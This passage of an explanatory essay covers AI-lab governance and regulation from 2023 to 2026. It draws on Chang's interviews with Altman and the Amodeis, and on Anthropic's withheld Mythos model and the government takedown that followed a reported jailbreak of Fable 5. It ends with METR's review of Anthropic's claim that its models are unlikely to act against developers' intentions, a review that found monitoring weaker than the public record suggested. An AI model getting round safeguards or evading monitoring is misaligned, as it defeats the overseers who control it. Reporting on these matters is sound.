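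Stargate made OpenAI less dependent on one company, and with more partners, no single backer is likely to have as much influence over OpenAI as Microsoft had in 2023. But the project did not spread control of AI much more widely. Only a handful of organisations can afford to take part in a project of this size, and those that do will want a return on it.

Less than two weeks before the podcast came out, Altman had testified to the Senate again. He told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI, which reversed his 2023 call for licences. But he had meant the licences for future models, and such models were much closer by 2025, so by his original reasoning the case for a licence had become stronger.

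Altman's account of who was responsible also changed. In September 2025 Tucker Carlson asked him who made the moral decisions behind ChatGPT's behaviour, and Altman said that he was the person to hold accountable. This was more direct than telling Chang that the board could fire him. But accountability requires someone who can impose consequences, and the events of November 2023 had made it less clear who could impose them on Altman.

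OpenAI settled its formal structure the following month. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors and held about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The nonprofit kept formal control, but employees and investors still had the financial stake that had worked against the board in 2023. Altman still supported some regulation, and in September 2026 he called for a basic federal framework.

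Chang also interviewed two other AI executives in June 2025. According to the episode descriptions in My Podcast Data, Nadella joined Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer to discuss Microsoft's history and its competition with rivals in AI, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce talked about AI agents. Nadella had told Chang in 2023 that companies can't run ahead of democratic norms. Microsoft took a more specific position in October 2026, when it called for global regulation and an emergency brake on AI. A brake implies that someone can stop a system, but this is still self-regulation if that someone is the company that built it.

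### Do rules protect the large labs?

Smaller companies have reason to be wary when the largest ones ask for rules. A safety test or a legal review may cost a startup about as much as it costs Google, and the startup has far less money. Rules on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, can also favour the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). They have a fair complaint if rivals copy work they paid for, but distillation is also one of the cheapest ways to catch up. Zuckerberg had told Chang that the main use of the largest Llama model would be as a "teacher" for smaller ones.

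In his 2026 essay, he asked Washington to remove hurdles that make it harder for American open models to compete. Meta is a large company, but the developers who build on its models are often small competitors.

The large labs' usual reply, which Altman gave in 2023, is that rules can exempt companies below a threshold. That spares most startups the cost of compliance, but it doesn't fully protect those that rely on open models. A regulator can order a lab to stop selling access to a closed model but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A cautious regulator would therefore have reason to be stricter about open releases, and small companies far below the threshold could lose the models they build on.

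## 2026: Anthropic's founders on backers, access and required testing

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five colleagues in 2021. Dario is chief executive of the company, which makes the Claude models, and Daniela runs it from day to day. When Chang interviewed them in spring 2026, Anthropic had just held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The edited episode came out on 10 June and the extended interview a week later. Between the two releases, the US government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline, an early test of several of the founders' answers.

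### Who is calling the shots

In the extended interview, Chang named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as Anthropic's biggest backers and said they were both partners and rivals, with their own agendas. She mentioned the "huge commercial milestones" tied to funding and asked who was "really calling the shots". Amodei replied, according to the Bloomberg Originals transcript, that he had long argued for export controls on AI chips to China. He said some chip makers disagreed, but he had kept making the argument after signing more partnerships. He said he was sure the backers wished he wouldn't, but that they benefited from the deals as much as Anthropic did.

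The example shows that Amodei can publicly disagree with a backer on a subject that matters to Nvidia, which sells the chips. But a backer can tolerate an unwelcome opinion and still influence decisions that matter more to the business, such as how fast Anthropic has to grow. Amodei did not mention the milestones.

He was more forthcoming about computing, which Chang raised soon afterwards. Anthropic had planned for its computing to grow tenfold in a year, but its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and customers were complaining about reliability. Amodei was relaxed about this, calling the market for computing liquid and saying a company that could use it well might have to wait only a month or two. If so, no single supplier could dictate terms to Anthropic. However, the suppliers he mentioned, Google and Amazon, are also Anthropic's backers, so switching between them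 may still leave it dependent on a backer.

The edited episode uses the same answer to show Amodei speaking openly about China. The narration says he is not afraid to criticise the US government and Anthropic's own partners for selling AI chips to China, and his remarks on export controls follow. Bloomberg Originals' transcript of the episode contains neither Chang's question about who calls the shots nor Amodei's remark that the backers benefit too, so viewers would not know that he was defending his independence from his investors.

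In June a backer affected Anthropic much more directly. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to keep users from its hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting round those safeguards, and the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. Amazon didn't need a board seat or a vote to help bring about the withdrawal of Anthropic's best product, though it may well have been right to report the flaw.

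Anthropic answered Chang's question more formally in its filing to go public in October. Fortune reported that the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and that its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven founders hold that share through a company of their own, and their control ends once that company has included fewer than three of them for 90 days.

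The founders therefore have the legal power to outvote the backers on most matters. That is a stronger reply than the one about chips, but it moves the concentration of power from the backers to the founders. In 2023 Altman cited his lack of super-voting shares as a reason not to worry about him, whereas Anthropic's founders jointly hold what is in effect a very powerful super-voting share.

The Trust is meant to be the check on the founders. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published the same day as the edited episode, that AI companies need more separation of power than ordinary businesses. He gave the Trust as an example and said the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. Like OpenAI's old directors, the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Those directors were able to fire their chief executive but not keep him out. It is unclear whether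 the Trust could prevail in a dispute with Anthropic's seven founders, who share about $200 billion almost evenly, according to Fortune. The Trust's powers have no end date, but they can be amended.

### Who gets Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Amodei told Chang that Mythos had found 271 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and thousands more inside private companies. He said some early users called it a super weapon and asked Anthropic not to release it.

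Chang raised the criticism that Anthropic was "effectively deciding who gets access and who doesn't", and asked why anyone should be comfortable with that concentration of power. The reply was that nobody had set out to decide who got the power, and that Anthropic had chosen the recipients because of a specific worry about cybersecurity. Deciding whom to include was complicated, and the company was trying to decide well but "might not do it perfectly".

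Daniela probably gave this answer. Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a repost of the episode, attributes it to her brother, but its speaker labels are unreliable. For example, they attribute part of an answer about social media companies to Chang. A summary of his full extended interview, which covers Mythos at length, doesn't mention this exchange.

Whoever said it, the answer is a good reason to restrict the model but a weaker reason for Anthropic to choose who gets it, because the same fear about hacking would justify letting a public agency draw up the list, although no agency had an established process for doing so in April. Admitting that the choice might be wrong makes the lack of outside review more important, since a hospital or bank that Anthropic left out would have to rely on Anthropic to reconsider.

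Chang asked Amodei about people who said that withholding Mythos was just good marketing. He replied that it had "hurt us enormously commercially". Some critics had pointed out that open-source models could find some of the same flaws. According to a summary of the extended interview by Bloomberg Originals, he responded that reproducing particular findings is not the same as matching everything Mythos can do.

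The lost revenue doesn't disprove the charge, because a company can lose sales and gain publicity from the same decision. Amodei also told Chang that Mythos had greatly accelerated research inside Anthropic, and would do the same for others if they had it. The restriction left Anthropic's researchers with a tool that most of their competitors lacked. This supports Chang's worry about concentration of power, though it doesn't mean Amodei held the model back to gain that advantage.

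He added that Anthropic could be more careful because it was now ahead commercially, and that a company in a weaker position would find such a decision very hard. This may reveal a weakness in self-regulation. If a company can be cautious only when it is ahead, it may stop being cautious in a bad year, and the companies behind it can't be expected to show much caution.

The warnings about Mythos also hurt Anthropic in a way it had probably not planned for. After the June order, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that Anthropic had talked about its product as a weapon so often that a government had finally believed it. Kahn (2026) quoted him in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* among the critics who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself.

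### Why the government shouldn't take over, and what it should do

Chang asked Amodei why the government would let a private company control such powerful technology instead of taking it over. He called this a very serious question and said he shared the concern. He said earlier powerful technologies such as nuclear weapons, the internet and GPS had started with government, whereas private companies had built AI and government was arriving late. He thought this "a dangerous and unstable situation" but opposed an outright takeover, because he was scared of either companies or government having the technology. He wanted required testing and auditing of models before release.

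Private inventors built the first cars and aeroplanes, so he overgeneralised when he claimed that his history held for every powerful technology. He also used cars and aeroplanes as comparisons in his essay, and they suit his proposal better than that history does, because governments came to set safety standards for the car industry without nationalising it.

Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then barred the company from its contracts. Amodei told Chang that, apart from those limits, it was not up to Anthropic to approve or veto particular military operations. She asked whether Claude had played a role in a US missile strike that had reportedly hit a girls' school in Iran and killed more than 150 people. He said he didn't know, but that a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic can't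 tell how the military used Claude in a strike, it will also struggle to tell whether the military has respected its limits.

Amodei had already expressed unease about his own power in a November 2025 *60 Minutes* interview, saying he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. Asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that he was then calling for "responsible and thoughtful regulation", a phrase broad enough to cover many policies. Anthropic was mainly advocating transparency at the time, and it supported state laws such as California's SB 53, which leave release decisions to developers.

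By June 2026 he was asking for much more. In his essay he proposed that a qualified third party test the most powerful models for four risks:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

Under Dario Amodei's plan, the government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the tests showed unacceptable risk. He told ABC News that this power should be narrow, and that the onus still "primarily falls on us" (*Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*, 2026). President Trump had already ordered agencies to develop classified tests for such models, but that scheme was formally voluntary, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US tech policy roundup* (2026). Altman had asked Congress for something like Amodei's plan in 2023 but opposed it by 2025, while Amodei became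 more supportive of such rules as Anthropic grew.

He wanted the regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In the interview, when Chang mentioned his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that civilisation collapses, he said that even an airline ten times safer than its rivals couldn't guarantee that its planes would never crash. Chang answered that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. Her reply is a good argument for the outside authority he wanted, because it is hard to answer if each airline decides for itself whether a plane is safe to fly.

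Two days after the essay came out, the government blocked Anthropic's models, though not in the way he had proposed. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said it had to switch both off for everyone. Officials told it about the jailbreak but gave no details of the security concern in their letter. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and that people could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It still supported a government power to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair, clear process set out in law and based on technical facts.

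Amodei's essay had asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions before the order was issued, which weakens the charge that Anthropic liked regulation only until it arrived. Both were real concerns, because Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. If the government had published a standard, outsiders could at least have checked. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June and Anthropic restored access to Fable.

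LawAI described the order as a de facto licensing regime and called for legislation to replace it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman, also wanted a capable government agency, but she told Axios that release is the wrong moment for the main check. Companies are in a hurry to launch, so they are likely to rush any check required beforehand. She preferred to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the public could use them. This is a serious objection to what Amodei told Chang, as Mythos shows. Anthropic's staff were using the model while the public couldn't, and thieves could have stolen it.

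### From the June framework to the October bill

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a detailed plan published alongside the essay, proposed rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those thresholds would exempt startups, which is the usual reply to the objection that rules entrench large labs. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would see the unredacted version and publish a review of it.

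The plan was less definite about blocking a model. Anthropic listed several options and suggested lawmakers might start with a lighter one. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web.

| | June framework | October draft bill |
|---|---|---|
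| Who may evaluate models | Government should explore licensing evaluators | Evaluators need no licence |
| Blocking a model | Several options, including agency orders and lawsuits | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Stay in force unless Congress passes an equally strong federal law | Federal law overrides some of them |

The critics' case is weakest on licensing, which Anthropic had only suggested exploring. The June options also included going through the courts, but imminent danger was then a reason to act before a court had ruled. In the October draft, imminent danger became a condition for blocking a model at all. A regulator would find that hard to meet, because a model might clearly be unsafe long before anyone could prove that a catastrophe was close.

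The provision on state laws is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it said Congress should leave such laws alone unless it passed something at least as strong. Anthropic called the provision's wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A draft meant to attract votes will usually be milder than what its supporters ideally want. Even so, the bill is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic was ready to accept as law.

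### Getting rivals to cooperate

Chang also reminded Amodei of an AI summit in India at which he and Altman had appeared to refuse to hold hands on stage. She asked how anyone could trust the people building the most important technology to cooperate on existential risk if they couldn't do that. He blamed the photograph on poor organisation. He said that some people in the industry were much more trustworthy than others, and that the trustworthy ones should get together and put the rest "in a position where they have to adopt the same standards". Some companies would follow a good example, he said, and others would go along because they would look bad if they didn't.

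Amodei's example of a trustworthy rival was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom he had known for 15 years and exchanged safety ideas with. Google also backs Anthropic and sells it computing, so the two companies have more reason to cooperate than most competitors do. Chang had asked about people who distrust each other, and for them Amodei's plan relies on embarrassment, which works only if customers or the public notice a lapse and care about it. The plan also doesn't extend to China. Amodei told ABC News that a pause in development would need every relevant player to agree and some way to verify it, and that he didn't trust China at all.

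His plan also carries a legal risk, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Public statements supporting the same policy are weak evidence of a secret deal, but the subscribers' worry is reasonable, because a few leading labs that can set everybody's standards can also protect themselves from competition. A law requiring the same tests of every large developer would avoid much of this problem, because the labs wouldn't have to agree on anything.

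The White House tried a voluntary route instead. Companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines will make it easy to see which companies have hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor can do much. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they may start work without agreed criteria for judging the controls.

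### What Anthropic has to earn

Near the end of the interview, Chang told Amodei that he stood to gain enormously from what he was building and asked why anyone should trust him. Amodei said distrust was "pretty rational" for people who knew nothing about Anthropic, and that the company would have to earn trust through its actions. Altman had relied on a board that could fire him, whereas Amodei was asking people to judge Anthropic's record. He could point to costly decisions such as cutting off access to its models in China, which he said had lost the company several hundred million dollars.

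Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, there and elsewhere, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Rogelberg also reports that Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" on a podcast that month.

Outsiders can also judge a company's record only as far as they can see it. In October METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, but it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR based its guess mostly on the limits of what the models could do, and little on Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the reassurance weakens as models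 improve.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting critics see this material. But anyone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and no federal law would stop Anthropic from refusing such a review next time.
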